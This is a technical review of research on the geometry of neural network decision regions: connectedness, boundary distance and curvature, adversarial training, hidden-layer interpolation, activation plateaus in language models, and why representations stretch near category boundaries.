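A connected region can still have a hole, as a ring does. Two different routes between the same two dog images form a loop. If a surface labelled "dog" throughout can fill the loop, one route can slide across it to the other without leaving the class. A hole inside the loop prevents this. A connected region without any such holes is called simply connected.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tried to fill such loops. They took four images with the same predicted label and joined them in a ring, using the path-finding procedure of Fawzi and colleagues. They then stretched a surface across the ring and checked its labels on a grid. A patch of the surface passed if all its grid points had the right label, or if its four corners had the right label and lay within half a grey level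 of one another, which is the distance produced by changing every colour value in the picture by half a step on its 256-level scale. They split each patch that failed into four smaller patches and moved any new corner with the wrong label back into the class, repeating this up to 14 levels deep.

They tested 1,000 loops in each of six ImageNet classifiers and filled all 6,000. No loop needed more than ten levels. The difficulty varied greatly between networks:

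| Classifier | Filled without any splitting | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ResNet-50 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 38.6% | 5,198 |
| Swin-T | 41.5% | 4,462 |

The three newer designs were the easiest, but each network had its own set of images, so the order doesn't show that newer designs have simpler regions. In about one class in five, even joining the same four images in a different order changed whether the surface needed splitting.

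The main weakness of the result is that a hole can fit between the points that Swaminathan and Akgün checked. They tested the method on an artificial region with a known hole. The method correctly failed to fill the loop around the hole when the hole's radius was half a grey level or more, but it missed holes with a radius of a quarter of a grey level or less. They also checked a denser grid on two of the Swin-T surfaces, where 8,444 of 8,450 points had the right label. The other six points all lay in patches that had passed because they were small.

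A change of half a grey level is small to the eye but can be enough to change a classifier's output. For a CIFAR-sized picture with colour values from 0 to 1, it is a distance of about 0.11, and many ordinary networks have a decision boundary that close to a test image in the worst direction. The surfaces don't follow the worst directions, which may be why the denser check found so few errors. They can also include invalid pictures, because the method allows colour values outside the normal range.

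On CIFAR-100, Swaminathan and Akgün filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. The first attempt at a surface had the right label at 82% of its points in the trained networks and 7% in the random ones. A failed attempt doesn't prove that there is a hole, because the procedure only ran out of levels. One random network gave the same label to all 10,000 test images, so before testing the random networks, Swaminathan and Akgün subtracted each class's average logit to obtain several regions. Together with the low-loss path in a random ResNet18, the result hints that high dimension alone may make regions connected, while training makes them easier to cross and fill.

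### How far away the boundary is

The regions are large and connected, but their boundaries pass very close to natural images. Paiton and colleagues measured how many directions lead to a nearby boundary. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the smallest pixel change that altered the label. They repeated the search, each time requiring the new change to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, until they had 50 directions. They then drew random directions within the space spanned by these 50 and located the boundary along each by binary search.

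Every test image had at least 50 directions of this kind, and the distance to the boundary grew slowly from one to the next. The boundary was usually close between these directions too. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or come from thin spikes in the boundary. The search may not find the smallest change at each step, and halving can land on a later crossing, so the true distances may be shorter. The figures also leave out directions that reached the boundary only outside the valid range of colours. For the ordinary network, these were up to 60% of the directions sampled.

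The ship network shows the same pattern in another way. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* compares the nearest boundary point with the one found by following the gradient, the direction in which the output initially changes fastest. The directions to the two points often differed by a wide angle, especially for images far from the boundary, but the point along the gradient was on average only 1.06 times as far away as the nearest one. Estimating the distance by assuming that the output kept changing at its initial rate was much less accurate, giving about half the true distance for the closest images and a twentieth or less for some others.

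### How much the boundary curves

The curvature of a circle with radius r is 1/r, so a tight bend has a high curvature. A decision boundary in CIFAR-10 pixel space has 3,071 dimensions and can bend differently in each. Its principal curvatures measure how much it bends along a particular set of perpendicular directions, including those in which it bends most. The mean curvature is the average of the principal curvatures. Paiton and colleagues treat curvature as positive where the boundary curls around the image and negative where it bends away.

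In a ReLU network, the boundary in pixel space consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. Its curvature is zero on every piece and undefined at the creases, even if the boundary as a whole is strongly bent. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks with ELUs, a smoothed variant of ReLUs, and report that this had little effect on accuracy. Their curvature figures are for these closely related networks rather than for ReLU networks.

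Fawzi and colleagues had earlier measured curvature for LeNet and Network in Network, two small networks trained on CIFAR-10. At the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 images, most principal curvatures were close to zero. The boundary bent strongly in only a few directions, with a bias towards negative curvature. These directions were largely the same from image to image. The researchers collected 200 of them from 100 training images and found that the boundary near new images bent along them too.

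Like Fawzi and colleagues, Paiton and colleagues find both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point, a negative average near natural images in ordinary networks, and much stronger bending in adversarial directions than in random ones. In one table, Fawzi and colleagues label the average near natural images as positive, but they treat it as negative in their text and detection method. The sign depends on which logit one subtracts from the other, so a swapped order may explain the mismatch.

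The negative average also explains how their detection method works. An adversarial example usually lies just past the boundary nearest to the original image, so the boundary bends the opposite way when seen from the example's position. In LeNet, the sign of the average curvature correctly identified 97% of unaltered images and 96% of adversarial ones. The method was less accurate for larger changes, which move the image farther from that part of the boundary.

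The two papers calculate curvature differently. To calculate the boundary's curvature, one must remove the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which is the direction of the gradient of the logit gap. The formula in Fawzi and colleagues' paper does this correctly only if the gradient has length one. Paiton and colleagues took the same formula from a later thesis and tested it on spheres of known radius. For a circle of radius 1, which has a curvature of 1, the average error was 24.

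They also fault a version that rescales the gradient first. In all nine of their tests, its error is exactly what one extra curvature of zero would cause, in the direction that should have been removed. One extra zero would hardly matter among the 3,072 values for a CIFAR-10 picture. Fawzi and colleagues describe their matrix as a projection, which would require the rescaling, so their code may have been correct even though the printed formula is not.

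Paiton and colleagues also compared boundary points that lie between two unaltered test images with those that lie between a test image and an adversarial example. The boundary curved less between two test images. This matters for a path from a cat to a dog because most of what is known about boundary curvature comes from points near adversarial examples.

The paper doesn't explain the difference, but measurements by Fawzi and colleagues suggest a possible reason. They calculated what share of a pixel change's length lies within their 200 shared directions. In LeNet, the share was 0.25 for random noise (about what one would expect for 200 out of 3,072 dimensions), 0.64 for adversarial changes and only 0.10 for the difference between two images. Adversarial changes therefore run largely along the directions in which the boundary bends, while a line between two images runs mostly outside them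 and may cross the boundary where it is flatter. This is a guess, because the share measures the direction of the line and not the shape of the boundary where the line crosses it.

A flatter boundary is not necessarily flat. If the boundary were a hyperplane, the output would stay at an exact tie along any line between two boundary points. In the ship network, the output did not stay tied along the plotted lines between boundary points, and along some of them it moved back and forth between the two classes.

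### What adversarial training changes

In adversarial training, a network learns from adversarial versions of its training images, each paired with the original label. Paiton and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, for which the changes in training had a length of up to 0.5. The table gives each network's accuracy after a step along the first and the tenth of the perpendicular directions described above:

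| Length of the step | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 17% |

In the ordinary network, a step of 0.1 in the worst direction changes the label of nearly half the correctly classified images. In the adversarially trained network, changing a similar share takes a step of between 0.5 and 1. Its boundary is several times farther from the images, though still close compared with the distance between two photographs.

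The boundary also became flatter, both between test images and near adversarial examples. The change was greatest close to the images and in the adversarial directions, and much smaller in random directions. The training method affected distance and curvature far more than the architecture did. A much larger wide ResNet gave results similar to the ResNet-50's.

In the ResNet-50, adversarial training also made the classes across the boundary more varied for most images. Paiton and colleagues measured this variety as an entropy, which is higher when there are more nearby classes and they are more evenly spread. For cats, the entropy rose from 1.56 to 1.97. In the wide ResNet, it fell from 1.53 to 1.41 for cats and rose for only six of the ten classes. So there is no firm evidence that adversarial training makes a path from a cat more or less likely to enter a third class.

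### Short routes and long routes

These findings mean that a cat photograph and a dog photograph have no single crossing point between them, even in pixel space. The straight line between them fades one animal into the other. Another route starts with an imperceptible adversarial change that turns the cat's label into "dog", then stays inside the "dog" region until it reaches the dog photograph. Fawzi and colleagues found such paths for all 1,000 adversarial images they tried, so such a route probably exists for most pairs of photographs.

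The straight line and the adversarial route begin and end with the same pictures but cross the boundary in very different places. If the colour values of a CIFAR-10 cat and dog typically differ by a quarter of the full range, the two pictures are about 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 13.9 apart. For an ordinary network, the adversarial route can cross after a distance of about 0.1, which is less than 1% of the way to the dog. The picture still shows the original cat at that point, and almost all of the visible change happens after the label has switched to "dog". For an adversarially trained network with its boundary 0.5 to 1 away, the earliest possible crossing is about 4% to 7% of the way along. The straight line might cross near the middle in both networks.

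Even two adversarial paths from the same image can differ in length and direction. For one image in the ship network, *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* compares the nearest boundary point with the result of a common attack that may move the image up to a distance of 0.5. The nearest boundary point was 0.178 away. The attack produced an image 0.494 away, in a direction about 13 degrees from that of the nearest boundary point, and the line to this image crossed the boundary long before its end.

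The route also affects how fast the representation seems to change. If the logit gap at the cat image is 6 and the straight line crosses the boundary halfway, the gap falls by an average of 0.9 per unit of distance before the crossing. On an adversarial route that crosses after 0.1 units, it falls by 60 per unit, almost 70 times as fast. The same network can therefore seem to change abruptly or gradually at the same boundary, depending on the direction of the path. The stretching account concerns only whether the representation moves faster near the boundary than elsewhere on the same path.

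## Interpolating inside the hidden layers

A path from a cat image to a dog image can also run between their activations in a hidden layer. If that path is straight, any sudden change in the output must come from the later layers.

### From a mixture to an output

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run both pictures up to the chosen layer and record their activation vectors, a and b.
2. Calculate a series of mixtures, h(α) = (1 − α)·a + α·b, for closely spaced values of α from 0 to 1. The mixing proportion α plays the same role as t on other paths.
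3. Put each mixture in place of the layer's own activations, a technique known as activation patching, and run the remaining layers.
4. Record the label, the logits or the activations of a later layer for each mixture.

This procedure gives the straight line between two photographs when it is applied to their pixels. At the last hidden layer, it gives the transition that can be calculated from the photographs' logits.

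The mixture must replace everything the later layers receive. A vision transformer, for example, keeps a separate vector for each patch of the picture, plus one that collects information for the label. Mixing only the label vector at an early layer would leave information about the cat in the patch vectors, so the label would probably remain "cat". In a convolutional network, the activations form a stack of maps, each recording where in the picture a feature occurs. Mixing combines the values at each position, so the halfway point overlays the features of the two pictures, much as a pixel blend overlays their colours. A cat's ear, for example, may be averaged with the grass in the same corner of the dog picture.

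Straight mixing also shortens the vector. If a and b are equally long and the angle between them is θ, the midpoint is only cos(θ/2) times as long. The mixture's direction also turns fastest at the midpoint, by a factor of 1/cos²(θ/2) compared with the ends:

| Angle between a and b | Length at the midpoint | Turning speed at the midpoint, relative to the ends |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.97 | 1.07 |
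| 60° | 0.87 | 1.33 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 2 |

The turning speed matters in transformers, because most of them contain layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. Their layers respond mainly to a vector's direction, so straight mixing can make their input change up to twice as fast in the middle, even if the network has learned nothing about categories. (For larger angles the factor is greater still, but vectors that come straight out of a ReLU contain no negative numbers and are never more than 90° apart.)

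Spherical interpolation avoids this by following an arc, h(α) = [sin((1 − α)θ)·a + sin(αθ)·b] / sin θ. The vector's direction turns at a constant rate, and its length stays the same if a and b are equally long. But neither method guarantees that the intermediate vectors resemble those of any natural picture.

### Counting the units that switch

One way to study the path between two activation vectors is to count how many ReLUs turn on or off along it. Black, Sharkey and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) for InceptionV1, a convolutional ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. For each activation vector, they recorded whether every unit from the chosen layer to the output was on (1) or off (0). The resulting binary code is different for each linear region, or polytope.

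The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions at which they differ. The codes 10110 and 10011, for example, differ in the third and fifth positions, so their Hamming distance is 2. Black and colleagues divided this number by the Euclidean distance between the two activation vectors to get the density of region boundaries. If the two vectors in this example are 4 apart, the density is 0.5. They needed to divide by distance because images of different classes tend to be farther apart, and a longer line would cross more boundaries anyway. The Hamming distance gives only the minimum number of boundaries crossed, since it misses any unit that switches on along the way and off again before the end.

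The density was higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). It grew in layers closer to the output and was absent in an untrained network, so training must produce it. Black and colleagues attribute this growth to the kinds of features each layer represents. Two pictures of dogs can have very different lines and curves, which early layers represent, but both show fur and a dog's face, which later layers represent.

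This comparison uses only the two ends of each path. To see where the boundaries lie, Black and colleagues also interpolated spherically between images of different classes and estimated the boundary density around each point from 150 random points nearby. In an example from an early layer, inception3a, the path passed through several other classes, as expected from the detour account. Boundary density was highest in the middle, where the label changed most often, but they call this trend relatively weak.

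Averaged over 200 interpolations per layer, the density in the early layers dipped on either side of the midpoint and rose around it. Black and colleagues take this as a sign that the mixtures had left the range of typical activations. In the later layers, the curve flattened. This makes it doubtful that class boundaries cause the rise, since we would then expect it to be clearest in the later layers, where same-class and different-class pairs differ most.

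Another of their experiments shows why the length of the mixed vector matters. When they scaled an activation vector down towards zero, the density of boundaries peaked about halfway, as if a dense shell of them surrounded the origin. The peak appeared even when they started from random noise, but not in an untrained network. A straight path between two activation vectors dips towards this shell, so it may cross extra boundaries unrelated to the two classes.

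Scaling the activation vectors up often changed the label in places where few units switched. For example, the classifier labeled an enlarged activation vector of a cougar "cheetah". The density of switching units therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether the label changes.

### Flat stretches and jumps in language models

The most detailed measurements of a network's output along such a path come from language models. These networks predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Most are transformers, which keep one vector for each token. Each layer adds its results to these vectors, and the running total is called the residual stream.

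Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, ran two prompts, A and B, through the first layer and recorded the vector of the last token in each. They then ran prompt A again and replaced its last vector with a mixture of the two. At each of 50 values of α, they measured

d(α) = ‖F(a) − F(a + α(b − a))‖,

where F gives the activations after the last layer. This is the distance between the normal output for prompt A and the output for the mixture. Dividing it by d(1) makes every curve run from 0 to 1, so a steady change gives a straight line with a slope of 1.

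Qwen2-0.5B, a small model, was given the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very". Its top prediction for the next word was "quiet" for the first prompt and "a" for the second. As the mixture moved from the first prompt to the second, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. The difference between the logits for "quiet" and "a" followed a similar curve. For two similar prompts, one about a cloud of mist and the other about a cloud of dust, the curve was nearly straight.

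Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions, where changes to the activations hardly affect the output. Dissimilar prompts lie in different regions, while similar prompts probably share one. Other researchers call the stretches where the output barely changes activation plateaus.

Tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts showed that the jump depends on training and model size. The models were from the OLMo and Qwen2 families and had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. With random weights, the median curve was close to a straight line. It became steeper as training progressed and was steeper in larger models. When Janiak and colleagues mixed the vectors after the seventh layer of the 28-layer Qwen2-1.5B instead of after the first, the curves were smoother but still jumped near the middle.

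The regions may separate last tokens rather than the meanings of whole prompts. In Qwen2-0.5B, the pairs whose curves never had a slope above 1.2 consistently shared a last token, and the pairs with slopes above 10 had different last tokens. After a single layer, the last vector probably still reflects mainly the last token, so two very different sentences that both end in "the" would have similar last vectors. Also, only the last vector changes along the path, so with two unrelated prompts, the path ends with the last vector of prompt B in the context of prompt A, a combination that no real text produces.

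Janiak and colleagues mention similar results for several other model families, except Gemma. However, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. Their test turns one activation vector in chosen directions instead of mixing two prompts, so the exception may depend on the method or on the version of Gemma.

### How thousands of switches can make one jump

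Janiak and colleagues found that a path crossing only one stable-region boundary in Qwen2-0.5B still switched hundreds or thousands of units. They counted the gates in the last layer whose sign differed between the two ends of the path. A gate is a number that controls how much of a unit's signal gets through, and a change in its sign is roughly equivalent to a ReLU turning on or off. A stable region therefore contains many linear regions.

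Two paths can have the same number of switches and only one of them have a jump, because one switch usually changes the network's calculation very little. Neighbouring linear regions differ in the state of a single unit, so they transform their inputs in almost the same way. Suppose a path has 1,000 switches, and each raises or lowers the slope of the output by 0.02. If the increases and decreases come in random order, they mostly cancel, and the slope typically ends up only about 0.02 × √1000 ≈ 0.6 from where it began. If 500 increases come just before the middle and 500 decreases just after it, the slope rises by 10 and falls back again, which produces a jump in the output near the middle.

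The switches seem to become denser near a jump. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, counted them at each step of an interpolation in GPT-2 Large, an older language model. The number of switches per unit of distance the activations moved rose moderately at the jump in most layers. It did not rise when interpolating between a pair of prompts that had no jump.

They also measured the representation speed, which is how far the activations in later layers moved at each step. This is a useful check because the output could move while keeping the same relative distance from both ends, which would leave the curve of distances flat. In their examples, the representation speed also peaked at the jump.

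The plateaus became flatter and the jump steeper as more layers separated the mixture from the measurement, though early layers had a stronger effect than later ones. To find out which parts of the layers were responsible, Shinkle and Heimersheim held the output of one type of block constant along the whole path. Doing this to the attention blocks, which pass information between tokens, made little difference. Doing it to the MLP blocks, which process each token's vector separately with a nonlinear function, removed the plateaus completely.

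A version of the model without layer normalisation gave almost the same curves, so the uneven rate at which linear mixtures change direction can't be the main cause of the jump. These experiments also used spherical interpolation. However, the results come mainly from example pairs, and the altered model originally had layer normalisation and was fine-tuned to work without it.

Small effects in each layer can compound into a steep jump because the chain rule multiplies them. If each layer stretches the middle of the path by 10%, 35 layers stretch it by a factor of 1.1³⁵ ≈ 28. In a 12-layer vision transformer, the 11 layers after the first would stretch it by a factor of only 1.1¹¹ ≈ 2.9. Image classifiers might therefore have much gentler jumps than large language models, even if their layers work in the same way.

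### What is known for image models

No published study appears to have measured such an output curve between two classes in an image classifier or a vision transformer. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) come closest in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, but they interpolated only within classes. They tested data2vec, a transformer that learns from unlabelled images, on ImageNet before and after fine-tuning it on the class labels. For the version without fine-tuning, they trained only a final linear layer to assign labels.

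In each layer, the researchers took pairs of images with the same predicted label, mixed their activation vectors in ten evenly spaced proportions, and ran each mixture through the remaining layers. A layer's score was the share of mixtures that kept the label. The last hidden layer always scores 100% because its decision regions are convex, so a straight path between two points in the same class never leaves that class.

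Mixtures kept their label far more often than they would if labels were random, and fine-tuning generally raised the scores. Images scored lower than the other kinds of data in the study, such as text and audio. Tětková and colleagues attribute this gap partly to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Classes that scored higher before fine-tuning tended to be recognised more accurately afterwards, though the correlation was weak (0.24).

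These results suggest that straight paths within a class often stay in it, but the logits can change a great deal while the label stays the same. The scores therefore don't show whether the logits stay nearly constant or move steadily towards the boundary. Repeating the experiment on paths from cats to dogs, and recording the logits as well as the labels, would provide much of the missing evidence.

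*Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026) is a proposal for a student thesis that would look for plateaus in ResNets and vision transformers. It mentions early findings without describing them, but it defines a plateau exactly. The plateau of an activation vector a is the largest connected set of activation vectors that contains a and whose outputs all lie within a distance r of the network's output for a. A larger r gives a larger plateau, so statements about a plateau's size mean little unless they also specify r.

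Under this definition, two pictures of cats can lie in the same decision region but on different plateaus, for instance if the network gives one a much higher cat logit than the other.

### Networks trained on mixtures

Ordinary training never includes mixed images, but some methods use them. Input mixup, the method Fisher and colleagues studied, mixes the pixels and labels of two images in the same random proportions, λ for the cat and 1 − λ for the dog.

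Manifold Mixup extends mixup to hidden layers. At each training step, it picks a layer at random, runs the images up to that layer, mixes their activation vectors and runs the remaining layers on the mixture. It mixes the labels as input mixup does. The interpolation test follows the same steps, except that it doesn't choose λ at random, so a network trained with Manifold Mixup has already been trained on the kind of mixture the test uses.

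With mixed labels, the loss is lowest when the probability of "cat" equals λ, so a network that had learned the task perfectly would change its probabilities at a constant rate along the path. Every path between a cat and a dog would have its crossing point at 0.5. The output curve would then reflect the rule for mixing labels and show little about how the network separates cats from dogs. Recent image classifiers are often trained with input mixup, so anyone who finds a smooth curve should check whether the network was trained this way.

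Manifold Mixup can still help to explain a jump. If a network trained with it kept its jump, unfamiliarity with mixtures could hardly be the cause. If the jump disappeared, it could be because the mixtures had become familiar or because the training labels had required a gradual change. Using other labels wouldn't resolve this ambiguity. For example, labelling every mixture by its larger ingredient would teach the network to jump at 0.5.

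### Learned categories or unfamiliar mixtures

A jump in an ordinary network could mean that its layers sort activations into the categories it has learned, or it could be a side effect of feeding the later layers vectors unlike any they received in training. Janiak and colleagues' networks with random weights had no jump, so the architecture alone doesn't produce one. But this result fits both explanations, because an untrained network has no training data for the mixtures to differ from.

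*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) measured how much GPT-2 small's predicted probabilities changed when real and random activation vectors were rotated in random directions. For real vectors, the probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. The random vectors had no such plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tested artificial vectors built from features extracted from GPT-2, and these also lacked plateaus like those of real vectors.

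Plateaus seem to form around activations that real inputs produce. If so, the midpoint between a cat's activations and a dog's would probably lie outside both plateaus, where the output is sensitive to small changes. Heimersheim and Mendel interpret plateaus as a form of error correction, in which later layers remove small disturbances. But they acknowledge that their result may show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations unlike those it normally produces.

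A simpler explanation is also possible. To classify natural inputs correctly, a network must keep its output fairly stable under the small variations among them. This alone would create flat areas around real activations, and the output would have to change somewhere between two areas with different answers. The jump would then depend on the learned categories, but its exact position could be an accident of how the network handles the unused space between those areas.

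The strongest evidence that learned features play a role comes from the 2026 study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim. They constructed a direction for each concept by averaging the differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated activation vectors towards one concept, another, or a mixture of both, and recorded the angle at which the output changed by more than a set amount.

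If a network responds only to the overall size of a disturbance, these angles trace an ellipse as the proportions of the mixture vary. If it is especially sensitive to the concepts, a mixture has to go further than either concept alone, and the curve bulges outside the ellipse. An exponent p describes the shape, with p = 2 for an ellipse and higher values for a bulge. Across six language models, concept directions gave p ≈ 2.3, whereas random directions gave p ≈ 2.

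This suggests that the edge of a plateau depends partly on what the network has learned, since a general reaction to unfamiliar vectors wouldn't be expected to treat concept directions differently. The effect is modest, though. If two concepts reach the edge at the same angle, an even mixture reaches it at an angle whose sine is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large, which is only about 5% larger for p = 2.3. One could run the same test on an image classifier by constructing a direction from "cat" to "dog" in the same way, subtracting the average activation vector of cats from that of dogs.

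A fair test on images would also need control paths of the same length within one class. If mixtures of two cats caused jumps as large as mixtures of a cat and a dog, the change of class could not explain the jumps. Similar prompts did give straighter curves in Janiak and colleagues' experiments, but the activation vectors of similar prompts are probably also closer together, which would keep their mixtures nearer to real activations.

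The choice of control can create a misleading difference. Heimersheim and Mendel had also reported that GPT-2 was more sensitive to changes in the direction of another real activation than to changes in random directions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) later found that the comparison was flawed because the random directions involved subtracting the original activation, and Heimersheim became less confident in the result. A path from a cat to a dog has the same complication, because each step along b − a removes some of the cat's activation vector as well as adding some of the dog's. Part of any change in the output may therefore come from removing the cat's vector rather than from adding the dog's.

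## Why representations stretch near a category boundary

A jump along a path through a hidden layer may come from the learned categories or from mixed activations that resemble no real ones. A series of realistic pictures that changes gradually from one class to another avoids such mixtures. Psychologists have long used such series to study categorical perception, the tendency to distinguish two stimuli better when they fall on opposite sides of a category boundary than when they are the same distance apart within one category.

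Liberman and colleagues (1957) found this effect in speech. They synthesised a series of syllables running from "ba" to "da" by changing one frequency pattern in even steps. American English speakers distinguished a "ba" from a "da" better than they distinguished two versions of "ba", even when the physical difference was the same.

Freedman and colleagues (2001) showed monkeys pictures that changed gradually from a dog to a cat. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal cite this among the studies in which single brain cells, apparently at the decision stage, responded to only one category. Freedman and colleagues (2003) later compared two brain regions. In both, responses differed more between pictures from different categories than between pictures from the same category. This effect was larger in the prefrontal cortex, which comes later in visual processing.

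According to Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, experiments have always found that listeners can tell apart two sounds from the same category, such as two versions of "ba", better than they could by comparing only the labels they had given to the sounds. This suggests that learning a category compresses the differences within it without erasing them. Early researchers thought that listeners compared only the labels, which would make the two versions of "ba" almost impossible to tell apart. The threshold account similarly puts the whole change in the readout.

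### Measuring the speed

On a path x(t), the representation speed at layer l is

v(t) = ‖dh(x(t))/dt‖ = ‖J(x(t))·x′(t)‖,

where h gives the layer's activations, J is its matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian) and x′(t) is the rate at which the picture changes. Computing the Jacobian is unnecessary in practice. One runs closely spaced pictures through the network and divides the distance between neighbouring activation vectors by the step δ:

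v(t) ≈ ‖h(x(t + δ)) − h(x(t))‖ / δ.

If the step is 0.1 and the two vectors are 2 apart, the speed is 20. If the steps are too large, this method can miss a narrow peak or underestimate the speed on a bend.

The representation's speed depends on both the network's sensitivity and how fast the picture changes. On a straight line in pixel space, the picture changes at a constant rate, so only the sensitivity can vary. An image generator may change the picture much more in one step than in the next, so a peak in speed could come from the generator. Plotting the pixel distance between neighbouring pictures alongside the speed helps identify such peaks.

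Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors. It makes layers of different sizes easier to compare, but it doesn't measure changes in a vector's length. It also exaggerates peaks in speed, because for small angles it grows with the square of the angle. An angle of 10° gives a cosine distance of 0.015 and 20° gives 0.060, so a peak four times as high means the representation turns only twice as fast.

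### From the training loss to a stretched representation

In *Category learning in deep neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) attribute the stretching to training with the cross-entropy loss. They treat a layer's activations as slightly noisy, so the same picture can produce slightly different vectors.

Averaged over all possible data, the cross-entropy loss has three parts:

- the uncertainty about the class that remains even for someone who knows the picture perfectly, which training can't reduce
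- the coding cost, which is the information about the class that the picture contains but the activations have lost
- the decoding cost, which arises when the readout makes poor use of the activations.

The information here is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the picture carries 0.69 units of information about the class and the activations carry 0.60, the missing 0.09 is the coding part of the loss, and no readout can recover it. Minimising the loss therefore includes maximising the information the activations carry about the class.

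To see what this means for the shape of the representation, suppose that a single number x gives a picture's position in a series from dog to cat. In a wide layer with little noise, the coding cost of the noise is approximately

½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] p(x) dx,

where p(x) is the density of the data at x.

The categorical Fisher information, F_cat, measures how sensitive the class probabilities are to a small change in x. For two classes it equals P′²/[P(1 − P)], where P is the true probability of "cat" and P′ is its rate of change. The neural Fisher information, F_code, measures how sensitive the activations are to the same change, relative to the noise. If every unit has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, F_code is v²/σ², where v is the representation speed with respect to x. With v = 10 and σ = 0.5, F_code is 400, so any unbiased estimate of x from the activations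 has a standard error of at least 1/√400 = 0.05.

The loss is lowest when F_code is large in the same places as F_cat. Near the boundary, a small error about x can change which class is more likely, so it helps to keep the noise small compared with how far the representation moves. The same error has little effect far from the boundary.

For example, if the probability of "cat" is P = 1/(1 + e^(−ax)), where a sets how steeply it rises, then the slope of P is aP(1 − P) and F_cat = a²P(1 − P). For a = 2, F_cat is 1.0 at the boundary, where P = 0.5, and 0.36 where P = 0.9.

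How closely the speed follows F_cat depends on what limits F_code, since a network that could raise F_code everywhere would have no reason to stretch one part more than another. If the limit is on the information that the activations carry about x, the best F_code is proportional to F_cat. If the limit is on the average of F_code, the best F_code is proportional only to the square root of F_cat. The last two columns give the resulting speeds as percentages of the speed at the boundary:

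| Probability of "cat" | Distance from the boundary | F_cat | Speed, limited information | Speed, limited average F_code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.36 | 60% | 77% |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 0.04 | 20% | 45% |

On a path from x = −5 to x = 5, the section where the probability of "cat" rises from 0.1 to 0.9 covers 22% of the range of x. When information is limited, this section covers about 60% of the distance the activations travel, so the transition is stretched but still gradual.

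A real classifier's readout puts a lower limit on the speed in the last hidden layer. The theory allows the readout to be any function of the activations, but classifiers use a linear map followed by softmax. For a classifier to give the correct probability everywhere in the worked case, its logit gap must change at the constant rate a. A step in activation space changes the gap by at most the length of the step times ‖w_cat − w_dog‖, so the speed can't fall below a/‖w_cat − w_dog‖, even deep inside a class. If the last layer's activations almost stop moving there, the network's probabilities must level off too.

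### Why the peak can lie off the boundary

One might expect F_cat to be highest exactly where the two classes tie. To show why it often isn't, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal write it as

F_cat = P(1 − P)·L′²,

where L = ln[P/(1 − P)] is the log odds of "cat" and L′ is its slope. The factor P(1 − P) always peaks at the boundary. If the log odds become steeper to one side, the product peaks on that side.

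For two Gaussian (bell-shaped) classes with equal spread, the log odds have a constant slope, so F_cat peaks on the boundary. With unequal spreads, the peak shifts towards the wider class. For example, if the narrow class is centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.6 and the wide class is centred at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.9, the boundary is at about −0.09 and the peak is at about 0.01. This shift is only 5% of the distance between the centres, and F_cat is about 4% higher at the peak than on the boundary. But the shift can be large if one class is much wider than the other.

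Training on mixed labels gives a much more extreme case. If a proportion λ of a mixup blend is cat, then P = λ and F_cat = 1/[λ(1 − λ)]. F_cat is 4 at the middle of the path, 11 for a blend that is 90% cat and 101 for one that is 99% cat. The representation should therefore move slowest in the middle and fastest near the unmixed images.

Fisher and colleagues' plots suggest this pattern for networks trained with mixup and cross-entropy loss. The researchers did not set out to test this theory, but their result fits it better than it fits the simple rule that representations stretch at boundaries. According to the theory, representations stretch where the class probabilities are most sensitive to the input, which with ordinary labels is usually close to the boundary.

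The size of the peak also depends on the direction of the path. With two classes, F_cat is highest in the direction where the log odds change fastest, and zero only in directions perpendicular to it. A path parallel to the boundary should show no peak, and one that crosses it at a shallow angle should show a weaker peak than one that crosses it head-on. With n classes, there are at most n − 1 sensitive directions.

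### What the theory assumes

The derivation depends on several assumptions:

- The classes overlap, so some inputs could belong to either.
- The relevant variation in the data has only a few underlying dimensions, far fewer than the layer has units.
- The activations are noisy, but the noise is small compared with the signal from the whole layer.
- The network has adapted to the full distribution of the data, not just to a finite training set.

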